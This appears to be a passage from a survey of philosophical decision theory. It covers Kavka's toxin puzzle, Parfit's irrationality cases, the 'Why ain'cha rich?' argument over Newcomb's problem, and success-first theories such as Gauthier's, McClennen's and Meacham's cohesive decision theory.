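The third argument is about cases where somebody pays you for a state of mind. The best known comes from the philosopher Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that you trust completely will check whether you have the intention. Once you have the money, you are free to change your mind and not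 drink the toxin.

You won't get the money if you sign while planning to intend to drink the toxin and then not drink it. A person with that plan doesn't intend to drink, and the scanner will detect this.

So you consider really drinking it, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness. Then you notice that the money will either be in your account by ten in the morning or not, and drinking in the afternoon can't change that. When the afternoon comes, you will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to do it. You can foresee this at midnight, which makes it hard to intend to drink. Kavka points out that a plan to form the intention now and drop it after midnight is at most an intention to intend.

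The billionaire's contract forbids you from hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or giving yourself a separate reason to drink, such as by agreeing to give everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't. You also can't find evidence that only drinkers get paid, because you are the first person to receive the offer. By midnight you are trying to force yourself to form the intention by repeating "I will drink that toxin".

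Kavka concludes that we can't intend things at will, any more than we can believe things at will. Our evidence limits what we can believe, and our reasons for acting limit what we can intend. In his toxin puzzle, you would win a million dollars for intending to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to actually drink it. For someone who judges choices by the reasoning behind them, this shows that a state of mind can be well worth having even when there is no reason to do the act it leads to.

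The pragmatist replies that you should drink the toxin, because people who would drink it get a million dollars and a day of illness, while people who would refuse it get nothing. An FDT agent can treat the scanner like Newcomb's predictor, since the scan result at midnight depends on what her procedure will choose in the afternoon. *Examining boxing and toxin* (Goldstein 2003) draws a similar parallel. Its Newcomb player wants to have a one-boxer's temperament while it can affect the prediction, and then to undergo an unplanned change of temperament in time to take both boxes.

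Some philosophers think a rational person can be resolute, sticking to a plan that goes against what she now prefers. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, reviews arguments for this and suggests that resolute people may not need burdensome ways of binding themselves in advance. Such a person could earn the million without a hypnotist, but she would also make herself ill the next afternoon, when the money was already in the bank. If she followed Kavka's reasoning instead, she would avoid the illness but probably never get the money.

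### Schelling's answer to armed robbery

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a case where becoming irrational is a person's best hope. He named it after Thomas Schelling, whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* inspired it. A robber breaks into Parfit's house and orders him to open the safe that holds his gold. The police are fifteen minutes away, and the robber will start shooting Parfit's children unless he has the gold in five. If Parfit hands it over, the robber may kill the whole family so that nobody can identify his car. If Parfit refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious.

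Parfit has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He drinks some and tells the robber that he loves his children, so please kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks him to go on, so threats are now useless. Parfit is also less likely to write down the robber's license plate number in this state, so the robber has less reason to kill him and might as well run.

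Parfit thinks that on any plausible theory, it is rational for him to take the drug but irrational to act as he does under its influence. He uses the case to argue against a principle many people find attractive. The principle is that if it is rational to give yourself a motive, and would be irrational to get rid of it, then acting on it can't be irrational. Parfit's madness meets both conditions while the robber is in the house, but what he does in that state is still irrational.

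David Gauthier, who defended a version of the principle, replied that the mad acts are useful because they convince the robber. Parfit then changed the story so that the robber sees him take the drug and knows what it does. Now Parfit burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and the burning achieves nothing. Gauthier's principle would still make the act rational, because it results from a condition that Parfit is better off being in.

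### From a good disposition to a rational act

In 2010, the philosopher Richard Chappell brought this argument to LessWrong in a post called *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, which opposed Yudkowsky's advice to start from the winners. He imagined a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone who is too rational. People would then benefit from being less rational, but Chappell argued that being rewarded for a disposition doesn't make the acts that follow from it any more reasonable.

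The fact that CDT favours becoming a one-boxer if you expect to meet a predictor tomorrow doesn't show that a theory recommending one-boxing is true. Parfit's objection to a similar argument about self-interest applies here. If CDT is true, a theory that contradicts it is false, however useful it might be to believe, and if CDT is false, its recommendation is no evidence for anything. A pragmatist could instead argue directly that a belief about rationality must be true if holding it is beneficial. On that view, as Parfit points out, a demon could make it true that only people called Bertie who wear pink bow ties act rationally, by rewarding everyone who believed it.

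The pragmatist's better reply is that these demons reward the reasoning itself, as Yudkowsky's alphabetical being did, and she excludes such cases as unfair. This deals with the brain-scanning demon and part of the robbery. The robber leaves because threats won't get the safe open, and a sober father who could convince him of that would do just as well without burning anything. So she can approve of the father's refusal to open the safe and still call the rest of his behavior mad. The toxin puzzle is harder to exclude because the billionaire pays anyone who intends to drink, however they came to intend it, so if she wants the million, she has to defend drinking the toxin.

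Chappell's main example, adapted from one of Parfit's, is harder still. Tom always carries out his threats, and everyone can see this. He straps on a bomb and makes his neighbour Joe shine his shoes. Joe then takes a pill that turns him, just as visibly, into someone who ignores all threats, and Tom leaves him alone. One day Tom has a mental glitch and threatens Joe again. Joe ignores the threat, and the bomb goes off.

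Tom had been responding to what Joe would do, not to how Joe reasoned, so the pragmatist can't dismiss the case as one that rewards a method of reasoning. She can say that Joe was right to ignore the last threat because ignoring threats was his best policy, even though he could see that doing so would kill him. Chappell thinks Joe was right to take the pill, but that ignoring the last threat was still a disastrous choice.

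## Does ending up poorer show that a choice was irrational?

One-boxers like to tease two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Behind the taunt is the best-known argument for taking one box. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes it in numbered steps from Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*. In outline:

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing brings in more on average than two-boxing.
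2. Everyone can see this.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT commits anyone who faces the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box. Evidentialists, who accept EDT, have often relied on this argument. Causalists, who accept CDT, think it goes wrong somewhere.

### From averages to options

The first step follows from the description of the problem, so no experiment is needed to check it. Causalists accept both steps. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis admits that two-boxers like himself can't claim to be surprised, because they knew what to expect.

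The third step is ambiguous. "One-boxing does better" could mean that people who take one box end up richer, which nobody denies, or that you would end up richer by taking one box, which causalists deny. In a 2021 blog post, *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz compares the argument to telling people that they should fly first class because everyone who does so is rich, even though buying the ticket wouldn't make them rich.

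Adding a premise that the rational option is always the one with the highest expected return would assume what the argument is supposed to prove, as Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019). The expected return here uses the probability of finding the million given that you take one box, so the added premise is just EDT. Wells thinks it is fairer to read the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Evidentialists predictably get richer than causalists in this game, and the simplest explanation seems to be that they choose better, so causalists have to offer a different one.

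### Riches for the irrational

Lewis answers that "we never were given any choice about whether to have a million." By the time he chose, his closed box was already empty. He quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who wrote in 1978 that if someone predicts behaviour very well and richly rewards the irrationality she predicts, irrational people will get rich. Lewis prefers to say that she "pre-rewards" them, so that nobody thinks the irrational choice causes the reward.

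Wells supports this explanation with a game he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as before, but the million is there only if an observer who looked at you yesterday judged that you have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, plays every month and always takes one box. Green, who has green eyes, always takes both. Blue usually makes $1,000,000 and Green usually makes $1,000, but nobody would infer that Blue is the better chooser. Blue throws away $1,000 every month, and Green couldn't have done better. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem works the same way. If the predictor uses a brain scan, one-boxers are rich because they tend to have some feature the scan detects, and people with that feature get a chance at the million.

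An evidentialist can point out that Green knows his eye colour, so taking one box would give him no new evidence about what is in the closed box, and under EDT he should take both. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, you don't know the result of your scan, and your choice is good evidence about it. So Bluecomb shows that a rich person may have chosen badly, which everyone should accept, but it leaves open whether one-boxers have.

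Ahmed, in *Frankfurt Cases and the Newcomb Problem*, attacks the two-boxers' defence that they had no opportunity to get the million. In a Frankfurt case, a man does something of his own accord, but somebody else would have made him do it if he had wavered. Philosophers who use these cases typically say that the man had no opportunity to do anything else. Ahmed argues that anyone who agrees with them can't also use the two-boxers' defence. This is a problem for causalists who accept the usual verdict on Frankfurt cases, but others can reject that verdict and keep the defence.

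Lewis hoped to show that Gibbard and Harper's moral was common ground. If a good enough predictor could make irrational people rich whichever theory of rationality was true, one-boxers would have to admit that being rich doesn't show that someone chose rationally. He concluded, with regret, that they don't have to admit this.

His reason is a short proof that the following game is impossible. A predictor announces that she will leave $1 million for people she expects to make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. Suppose that choice is taking one box. Then taking one box is excellent evidence that the million is there, which makes it the rational choice under EDT. Supposing that the irrational choice is taking both boxes leads to the same contradiction. And if EDT ranks the two choices equally, the predictor never leaves the million, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000 and the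 choices weren't equal.

An evidentialist therefore never expects, when she chooses, that the predictor has rewarded only the choice she considers irrational. Two-boxers do expect this in Newcomb's problem. Lewis called the dispute a standoff because two-boxers can consistently say that ending up poorer is no evidence that they chose irrationally, and one-boxers can consistently say that it is strong evidence.

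### Who faces the same choice?

The standoff has lasted because the two sides disagree about whom to compare. Schwarz imagines giving a dinner for decision theorists. Guests who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while guests who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT guests eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT, since the two groups weren't offered the same choice.

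Everyone can agree about the dinner, but in Newcomb's problem it is less clear who counts as having the same choice. Schwarz would hold fixed whatever is outside the agent's control, including the contents of the closed box. So he would compare people who have a million in front of them only with each other, and two-boxers would always come out $1,000 ahead. In his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed compares people who have the same information when they choose. Nobody can see into the closed box, so he compares all the players together, and one-boxers do better. Defenders of FDT go further and count two players as facing the same problem even if one sees a full box and the other sees an empty one.

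| Compare people who have | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version |
|---|---|---|
| The same box contents | Two-boxers do better | Two-boxers do better |
| The same information | One-boxers do better | Two-boxers do better |
| The same rules of the game | One-boxers do better | One-boxers do better |

Ahmed agrees that you would get more by taking both boxes, whatever the closed one contains. He thinks this is irrelevant, because people who pay attention to such facts consistently end up worse off. Schwarz replies that practical rationality is about doing the best you can in the situation you are in. He admits that he can't justify his comparison to someone who doesn't already share his view, but he thinks Ahmed and the defenders of FDT can't justify theirs either.

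If that is right, the argument ends in deadlock, because each side picks the comparison that its own theory favours. This is worse for one-boxers, who were trying to prove that two-boxing is irrational. Two-boxers only have to show that the argument gives them no reason to change their minds.

### Wealth held and wealth created

A two-boxer could say that riches have nothing to do with rationality, but that seems drastic when the only aim of the game is to make money. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow looks for a better answer through a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box on a game show, and Chloe, who takes both.

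Chloe's first idea is to imagine playing the same game over and over. Given that you make a certain choice, you should expect a certain long run of games, and the choice is irrational if the other option would have paid more over that run. Erica's choice is irrational by this test, because her closed boxes usually hold a million dollars and she could have had another $1,000 each time. But the test fails in a game with two doors. A predictor has put $100 behind the door it expects you to leave shut, and it is right 80% of the time. Whichever door you open, you get $20 on average and would have got $80 from the other. The test therefore makes both choices irrational, although there is surely nothing wrong with opening one of the doors.

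Chloe then tries judging whole strategies, including random ones, and calculating as if nobody could predict which option she would take. Erica tests this on a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected you to take Y, and nothing if it expected you to take X. The predictor is right 90% of the time. On this proposal, Chloe should take X seven times out of eight, which earns her $11.25 on average, while Erica takes Y every time and gets $20. Chloe can say that she would have done as well as anyone if she had been unpredictable, but she knows that she is predictable, and she gives the idea up.

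Her last proposal is to measure what a choice adds by comparing what you got with what the other option would have brought you, leaving the money where the predictor put it. Two-boxing earns $1,000 by this measure and one-boxing loses $1,000. Opening either door loses $60, so you may open whichever you like. Chloe compares Erica to an heir whose fortune doesn't show that he invested wisely, since most of it was his before he made any decisions.

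In the envelope game, people who take X average $10 and would have got $20 from Y, so they lose $10. People who take Y get $20 but would have averaged $90 from X, so they lose $70. Chloe therefore has to take X, where the loss is smaller, and she ends up with half as much as Erica. She accepts this and says the world sometimes rewards irrational people. Erica replies that she gave up the thousand to get the million, Chloe says the million was there anyway, and neither persuades the other.

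Gallow's measure lets a two-boxer explain how wealth relates to rationality. The wealth that someone's choices create is a sign that they chose well, even if the wealth they end up with may not be. But only someone who already credits choices with just what they cause will want to measure wealth this way, so the measure doesn't settle the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers.

### Cases where evidentialists end up poorer

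Several philosophers have tried to use the taunt against evidentialists by describing games in which evidentialists foreseeably lose. Arntzenius (2008) gives a baseball example in *No Regrets*. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. In the long run, betting on the Yankees makes an average of 70 cents a game, and betting on the Red Sox loses the same amount.

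Before each bet, though, a perfect predictor tells you whether you will win it. If you hear that you will win, a bet on the Red Sox would gain you $2 and a bet on the Yankees $1. If you hear that you will lose, the Red Sox bet would cost you $1 and the Yankees bet $2. So an evidentialist always bets on the Red Sox and loses money over time. A causalist reasons that her bet has no effect on the game, so she keeps betting on the Yankees and makes money over time.

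The causalist succeeds only if she has no opinion about which bet she will place, an assumption Arntzenius makes in a footnote. If she expected to back the Yankees and then heard that she would lose, she could infer that the Red Sox were about to win, and she would want to switch. Ahmed and Price also object that the story is subtly incoherent, for reasons drawn from the philosopher Michael Dummett's work on backward causation, and that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of bets. As Schwarz explains Ahmed's view, the fair comparison is between people who have heard the same announcement. Among people who hear that they will win, those who back the Red Sox get $2 and those who back the Yankees get $1. Schwarz answers that this grouping already assumes EDT.

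Wells tried to build a case in which nobody could complain of having worse opportunities than anyone else. In the first part, a fair coin decides whether a box holds a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. You can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Taking it for free gains $1,000 on average, and buying it loses $2,000. Everyone faces the same odds, so if buyers end up poorer in this game, it is because of what they chose.

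Wells then adds a predictor and a light. After the coin has determined what is in the box, the predictor forecasts whether you will buy it and sets the light accordingly.

| | She expects you to take it for free | She expects you to buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Check in the box | Light on | On or off, by coin toss |
| Invoice in the box | On or off, by coin toss | Light off |

You can look at the light before you decide about the box, or you can pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

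An evidentialist who fully trusts the predictor buys the box whether she sees that the light is on or off. If the light is on, buying the box is evidence that the predictor expected her to buy it, and in that case the light can be on only if the box holds the check. Buying therefore looks like a certain gain of $3,000, while taking the box for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the invoice, for an average gain of about $2,667. If the light is off, taking the box for free looks like a certain loss of $4,000, while buying it loses about $3,667 on average.

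She can work all this out before she looks, while she still thinks buying the box is a bad idea. So she pays $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever it shows, and gains $1,000 on average. The same coin determines the box's contents for both of them. The evidentialist has to envy the causalist's choices, which the no-envy principle forbids. Wells sees no way for the evidentialist to avoid this result, and so rejects EDT.

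She could object that she would do just as well if she could precommit to taking the box for free. Wells replies that the causalist can't precommit either and doesn't need to.

Ahmed answered Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). He finds four possible decision problems in Wells's example and argues that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each. He also gives his own case, in which causalists have the same opportunities as evidentialists and end up poorer. As Weatherson explains the reply, Wells's two players are in different positions when they decide whether to look, because the evidentialist knows that she would go on to buy the box and the causalist knows that she wouldn't. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, reject EDT but agree with Ahmed about this.

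If the reply is right that it is unfair to compare people who expect different things of themselves, the comparison may also be unfair in Newcomb's problem, which the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument was made for. Weatherson points out that the players there also have different expectations, since the causalist thinks her closed box is empty and the evidentialist thinks hers is full. An evidentialist could answer that someone facing Newcomb's problem may not yet know what she will choose, but the argument is aimed at committed two-boxers, who do know.

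### A game with a coin and a demon

Weatherson adds a case of his own to which this complaint doesn't apply. Chooser sees how a fair coin has landed, and Demon doesn't. Chooser then says "Up" or "Down", and Demon tries to guess the coin. Demon cares only about guessing correctly. Before the game he predicted, almost infallibly, what Chooser would say if the coin landed heads and what she would say if it landed tails. Chooser's payoffs, in units of utility, are:

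| Coin | Chooser says | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

If the coin lands heads, Chooser should say Up under any theory, because Up pays at least 40 and Down pays nothing. Demon knows this too. The theories can disagree only about what to do when the coin lands tails.

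Suppose the coin lands tails and Chooser is an evidentialist. If she says Down, Demon almost certainly predicted that she would say Up for heads and Down for tails. He will then work out that the coin landed tails, and she will get 44. If she says Up, he almost certainly predicted that she would say Up either way. He then learns nothing from her answer, so he guesses at random, and she gets (40 + 28) ÷ 2 = 34 on average. This is less than 44, so she says Down.

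A causalist considers what each answer would achieve, given what Demon has already predicted for tails:

- If he predicted Up, then Up would get her 34 on average. Down would surprise him, so he would guess at random and she would average (0 + 44) ÷ 2 = 22.
- If he predicted Down, then Up would make him think the coin had landed heads, and she would get 40. Down would get her 44.

Neither answer is better in both cases, and causalists don't agree on what to do when that happens. According to Weatherson, there are now at least four families of causal theories, and Arntzenius would side with the evidentialist here. On Gallow's measure, Up scores 34 − 22 = 12 and Down scores 44 − 40 = 4, so Chooser should say Up.

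The evidentialist gets 40 when the coin lands heads and 44 when it lands tails, for an average of 42. Gallow's follower says Up every time, so Demon always has to guess, and she averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) ÷ 4 = 127.

The evidentialist gets 44 when the coin lands tails, which is the most she could have got. When it lands heads, she misses her chance at the 400, because she would have said Down for tails and so saying Up reveals how the coin landed. On seeing tails, both players believe that they would have said Up for heads and that Demon predicted this, so the evidentialist can't attribute the gap between their winnings to different beliefs.

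Weatherson doesn't treat this as a refutation of EDT. If we replace the 400 with another positive number, x, Gallow's follower averages (108 + x) ÷ 4, which is more than 42 only if x is more than 60. But x is a payoff for heads, and the theories disagree only about tails. Changing x from 50 to 70 therefore changes which player ends up richer on average without changing what either should do.

This happens because the argument favors whichever theory you would have done best to adopt at the start. Under both EDT and Gallow's theory, you consider only what can still happen. So Weatherson thinks an evidentialist can't coherently appeal to the argument, and he suspects the same is true of anyone else with a forward-looking theory. He leaves open whether defenders of FDT can use it. They evaluate a whole policy for responding, and someone who chose her answers for heads and tails together before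 the game would say Up both times.

### Paying for better news

Isaacs and Levinstein wanted a simpler case, without a mysterious predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin in private. They will release John unharmed if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First he spends two rounds in a cell where a light flashes green or red. In each round, the light has a 90% chance of being green if the coin landed heads, and a 90% chance of being red if it landed tails. When John sees red, he can pay $1 to guarantee a red light in any later round. The kidnappers erase his memory after he decides. He is certain that he makes the same decision whenever he sees red. He now sees red and doesn't know which round it is.

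If John doesn't pay, the red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does pay, the light is weaker evidence. He might be in the second round with a light that he rigged himself, or have seen green in the first round, which would bring the chance down to 50%. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate an overall chance of about 86.7%. They use a version in which one flash is bright and the other dim, so that John never has the same experience twice and the standard views about such cases agree on the probability. Under EDT he should pay, as long as he minds torture far more than losing a dollar. But paying has no effect on the coin, and under both CDT and FDT he should keep his money.

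Payers end up poorer, and the kidnappers torture them just as often as they torture non-payers. Isaacs and Levinstein adapt Ahmed and Price's numbered argument to this case. In their version, not paying foreseeably does better, so EDT commits John to the foreseeably worse option. They compare John to a person with migraines who gets a warning the day before each one. That person could pay for extra false alarms to make each alarm less worrying, but this wouldn't prevent any migraines.

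An evidentialist could still find a comparison that favours paying. Payers are about to be tortured in a smaller share of the moments when they see a red light than non-payers are. But payers lower that share by giving themselves extra red lights. In Newcomb's problem, the people favoured by the evidentialist's comparison do have more money, whereas here they have gained nothing and are a dollar or two poorer. This case is therefore a better objection to EDT than the baseball bets. It isn't an objection to one-boxing, which FDT also supports, and Isaacs and Levinstein concede that EDT might give a different answer if it also required that you still favour an act once you are sure you will do it.

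### What is left of the taunt

The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument shows that causalists foreseeably do worse than one-boxers in Newcomb's problem. But followers of nearly every theory foreseeably do worse than somebody else in some setting. Evidentialists do worse than Gallow's followers in the game with the demon, and both do worse than people who would leave the $1,000 when the boxes are transparent. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that FDT's followers also do worse in some settings. As Weatherson says, showing that one theory does better than another in a single problem means little unless there is no problem where it does worse. Without proof of that, you would have to decide how much each problem should count.

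Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, suggest that the taunt still stings because missing out on riches makes a person look absurd, which is different from being irrational. They imagine that you ignore a superstitious friend and walk under a ladder. You immediately trip, your keys fall down a drain, and a car flattens your hat. These mishaps make you look ridiculous, even though you made the right decision.

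In Newcomb's problem, each side can point to money the other didn't get. A one-boxer can ask why the two-boxer isn't rich, and the two-boxer can ask why the one-boxer didn't take the extra $1,000. Neither question gives the other person a reason to change her mind. Bourne and Caddick Bourne quote Joyce's remark about Rachel, a two-boxer, and Irene, a one-boxer. According to Joyce, if Rachel asks Irene why she didn't take the extra $1,000 and Irene responds by asking why Rachel isn't rich, Irene has changed the subject. A one-boxer who finds her box empty looks more foolish than anyone, although she did nothing wrong by her own standards.

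This explains well why the exchange embarrasses people who think they have already answered it. But the fall after the ladder was a coincidence, whereas two-boxers can predict that they will end up poorer. If people who walked under ladders nearly always fell over, somebody who kept doing it would need to give his friend a better explanation than bad luck. The two-boxer's explanation is that taking the second box didn't make him poor. One-boxers agree that it didn't cause the closed box to be empty, but they dispute whether that is enough to excuse him.

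## What should be judged: single acts, rules or whole agents?

When a two-boxer says that taking the second box didn't make him poor, he is talking about one act. A one-boxer who replies that people who choose as he does nearly always end up poor is talking about the two-boxer's way of choosing, which he already had when the predictor made her forecast. Both can be right, and some philosophers have concluded that the two sides are testing different things. They disagree about what to do next. One proposal is to test ways of choosing and let the winning one determine which acts are rational. Another is to judge acts and ways of choosing separately and accept that the verdicts sometimes conflict.

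### Decision problems as experiments

Preston Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares decision theorists to scientists who test medicines. A pharmacologist gives patients different treatments, keeps everything else as equal as she can, and records what happens to the disease. The treatment is her independent variable, and the patients' health is her dependent variable. In Greene's version, the dependent variable is how far agents achieve their goals, whatever those goals are. Decision theorists don't have to run the experiment, because the description of a problem already determines the result.

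Greene takes the idea from Thomas Schelling. Two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails", and both are paid if their answers match. Matching on heads is as good as matching on tails, so under standard game theory they have no reason to prefer either. If they picked at random, they would win half the time, but in practice a large majority of people say "heads", so they win more often. Schelling concluded that the best available rule for such a game is a rational rule, "whatever its rationalization". Greene likewise wants decision theorists to find out what succeeds before they look for the principles behind it.

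But a drug trial uses real patients, while a decision problem usually describes what somebody believes. If the predictor is a fraud, one-boxers may find nothing in the closed box, yet most decision theorists think that what is rational for you depends on your beliefs about her, not on the facts. Greene therefore has the experimenter build a situation in which the agent's beliefs are accurate. If you are 99% confident that the prediction matches your choice, it matches in 99% of the trials. You can then work out how each choice, or each kind of chooser, does on average. Greene points out that anyone who says one-boxers get rich is already treating the agent's beliefs as accurate, since Nozick's text guarantees only that you trust the predictor. He also gives the agents unlimited brainpower and excludes experiments that reward people for using a particular theory by name.

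### Changing the act or changing the theory

The experimenter still has to decide what to vary. If she varies the act to find out what it causes, she must hold fixed everything it doesn't cause, including the forecast and the contents of the closed box. She will find that everyone who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more than they would have got by taking one. The result is the same if the boxes are transparent, because taking both adds $1,000 whether the subject sees a million dollars or an empty box.

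Now suppose she varies the subjects' decision theory before the predictor examines them, giving some a theory that leads them to take one box and others a theory that leads them to take both. The theory influences the forecast, which determines what goes into the box, so the one-boxers end up far richer on average, whether or not the boxes are transparent.

On Greene's view, you can favour one-boxing and still care only about effects, as causal theorists do, as long as you look at the effects of using a theory. Evidentialists can run their own experiment, in which they vary the act and let the forecast vary with it. This measures a correlation, which is all they want to know.

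For the smoking lesion, Greene uses the philosopher Andy Egan's version, in which a smoker called Susan doesn't think that her decision or her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion. In the experiment, the same share of people must therefore have the lesion whatever they choose and whatever theory they use, so Susan should smoke. If her theory had helped to cause the lesion, her problem would be equivalent to Newcomb's problem.

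| What the experimenter varies | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act, with the forecast or lesion held fixed | Both boxes | Both boxes | Smoke |
| The act, with the forecast or lesion free to vary | One box | Both boxes | Refrain, without the tickle defence |
| The decision theory | One box | One box | Smoke |

The bottom row has the answers that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted from FDT, and Greene gets them without asking anyone to imagine that a mathematical function had a different output. But the experimental method doesn't determine which row to use. An act can serve as the independent variable just as well as a theory can, so Greene needs a separate reason to prefer theories.

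Greene's main reason is that weakness, ignorance and bad luck can all keep you from getting what you want, and it would be odd to add rationality to the list. He thinks that among agents with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the ones who tend to do best are the most rational. He had already developed this idea in his dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013), where he compares it with reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A rational decision would similarly be one that reliably produces whatever is of value, given what the agent believes. He argues that this makes rationality useful in explanations. We can say that someone did badly because she was irrational, and predict that over a long enough time people will drift towards rules that work, because the other rules keep hurting them.

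A two-boxer can deny that the agents in this comparison had the same luck, since most of the one-boxers faced a full box. The experimental method hasn't resolved this old disagreement about whom to compare. Greene also mentions a practical advantage. An act has the same results however you arrive at it, so comparing methods for people who have little time to think requires varying the methods. Doing the same for ideal agents would give decision theorists a single research programme, but that convenience isn't evidence about what is rational.

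Varying theories looks more attractive in Death in Damascus, a case from Gibbard and Harper. Death fills in his appointment book weeks ahead by predicting where people will be. A man with an appointment tomorrow can go to Damascus or Aleppo, and he dies if Death is waiting in the city he picks. As soon as he leans towards Damascus, he has reason to think Death is there, so Aleppo looks safer, but once he leans towards Aleppo, Damascus looks safer. An experimenter who varies the act therefore can't get a stable result, whereas one who varies the theory immediately finds that nearly everybody dies whatever theory they use.

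In Ahmed's version, the man can also pay $1 to let a coin decide where he goes, and Death can't predict the coin. About half of the people who pay survive, while nearly all the others die, so it is much better to have a theory that leads you to pay. But going to Damascus after tossing a coin seems to have the same effects as going there without tossing one, apart from the lost dollar, so it is hard to justify paying by the effects of the act. Greene suggests that causalists can justify paying if, as Joyce thinks, the man's deliberation ends in a tie. He then needs some way to break the tie, and the coin is less likely than any predictable method to send him to the wrong city.

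### Eve and the apple

The trouble can arise without a predictor, as in a case that Meacham (2009) discusses in *Binding and Its Consequences* and takes from Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter 30 seconds later, then an eighth 15 seconds after that, and so on, making infinitely many offers in a minute. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she must leave the Garden of Eden and loses 10 units. She believes that her decision about one piece doesn't affect her decisions about the others.

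One more piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so whatever else Eve does, she is better off accepting the piece in front of her. She reasons this way every time, accepts every piece, and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she had stopped after 100 pieces, she would have had nearly the whole apple and stayed in Eden. She could foresee this outcome, yet she never made a choice that was worse than its alternative.

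Arntzenius and his colleagues blame Eve's inability to bind herself. If she could commit irrevocably to stopping at some point, both CDT and EDT would lead her to do it. Meacham agrees that she would then be fine, but replies that the ability to bind herself would give her extra options and so make it a different problem. He would excuse a theory for leading her out of Eden only if no theory could keep her there without binding, and some theories can.

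Meacham also takes up Skyrms's question of whether a person who used a theory to choose a theory would choose the same one. A causalist picking a theory for Eve wouldn't pick CDT. An evidentialist who expected to meet the transparent boxes wouldn't pick EDT, because people who leave the $1,000 behind do better in that case. Meacham sets aside people who expect to change their values, forget things, or break whatever rule they adopt, since anyone might choose a different theory for them than the one used to choose. The results for Eve and the transparent boxes are awkward for both standard theories, but Parfit would say that a theory can be true and still be bad to follow.

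### Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham

Greene calls a theory "success-first" if people propose it because its followers do well. He examines three such theories, which all keep expected utility maximization but apply it to plans made at some earlier point.

Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) introduced the "constrained maximizer", an agent who considers what it would have been best to plan to do as well as what is best now. In Greene's wording of the rule, if following a plan maximized expected utility at some earlier time, and the plan includes doing A now, you should do A now. The rule doesn't specify which earlier time, so it gives no definite advice. In Newcomb's problem, the best plan before the predictor made her forecast was to take one box, but a minute after the forecast it was to take both. Gauthier later retreated to a weaker view, that you should carry out a plan only if doing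 so leaves you better off than if you had never made it. This can support keeping a promise that has already benefited you. It doesn't work for threats, because carrying out a failed threat usually leaves you worse off than if you had never made it, and anyone who can predict you will know that you won't carry it out.

Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser", from 1990, fixes the time by using resolutions that the agent really made. She resolves to follow the plan she sees is best, and later acts on that resolution even if something else has come to look better. Greene compares this to dropping an anchor. If she learns today that a predictor will forecast her choice tomorrow, she resolves to take one box, does so, and collects the million. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, however, she hears about the predictor only after the forecast. She had no occasion to resolve anything, so under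 McClennen's theory she takes both boxes.

Meacham wanted a rule that works without any warning. You should do whatever you would have wanted to bind yourself to do, even if the possibility never crossed your mind. His 2009 draft calls this "committal" decision theory, and Greene discusses it under its later name, "cohesive" decision theory. The agent ranks comprehensive strategies, each of which picks an act for every decision problem she could ever face:

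CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × u(w)

CS is a comprehensive strategy, w stands for each possible world, and u(w) is the utility of that world. The agent's initial credences, ic, are how probable she considered things at the very start, or how probable she ought to consider them if she had no evidence. The colon can mean "given that I follow this strategy", which makes the theory evidential, or "if I were to follow it", which makes it causal. The agent finds the strategy with the highest score and does what it prescribes for her present situation.

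In ordinary cases, choosing a policy at the start leads to the same action as choosing an act now. MacAskill worries in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT lets beliefs you have long since revised decide what you do today. Suppose you used to think you liked avocado sandwiches better than hummus, then tasted both and found you prefer hummus. He says that, judged by your old beliefs, you should order the avocado. Abram Demski, an AI researcher who defends UDT, replied in a comment that even by your old beliefs, the best policy was to order whichever one you turned out to like. Meacham makes the same point about his own theory. A strategy takes your current beliefs as an input, so what you have learned affects what you do, but not how you rank the strategies.

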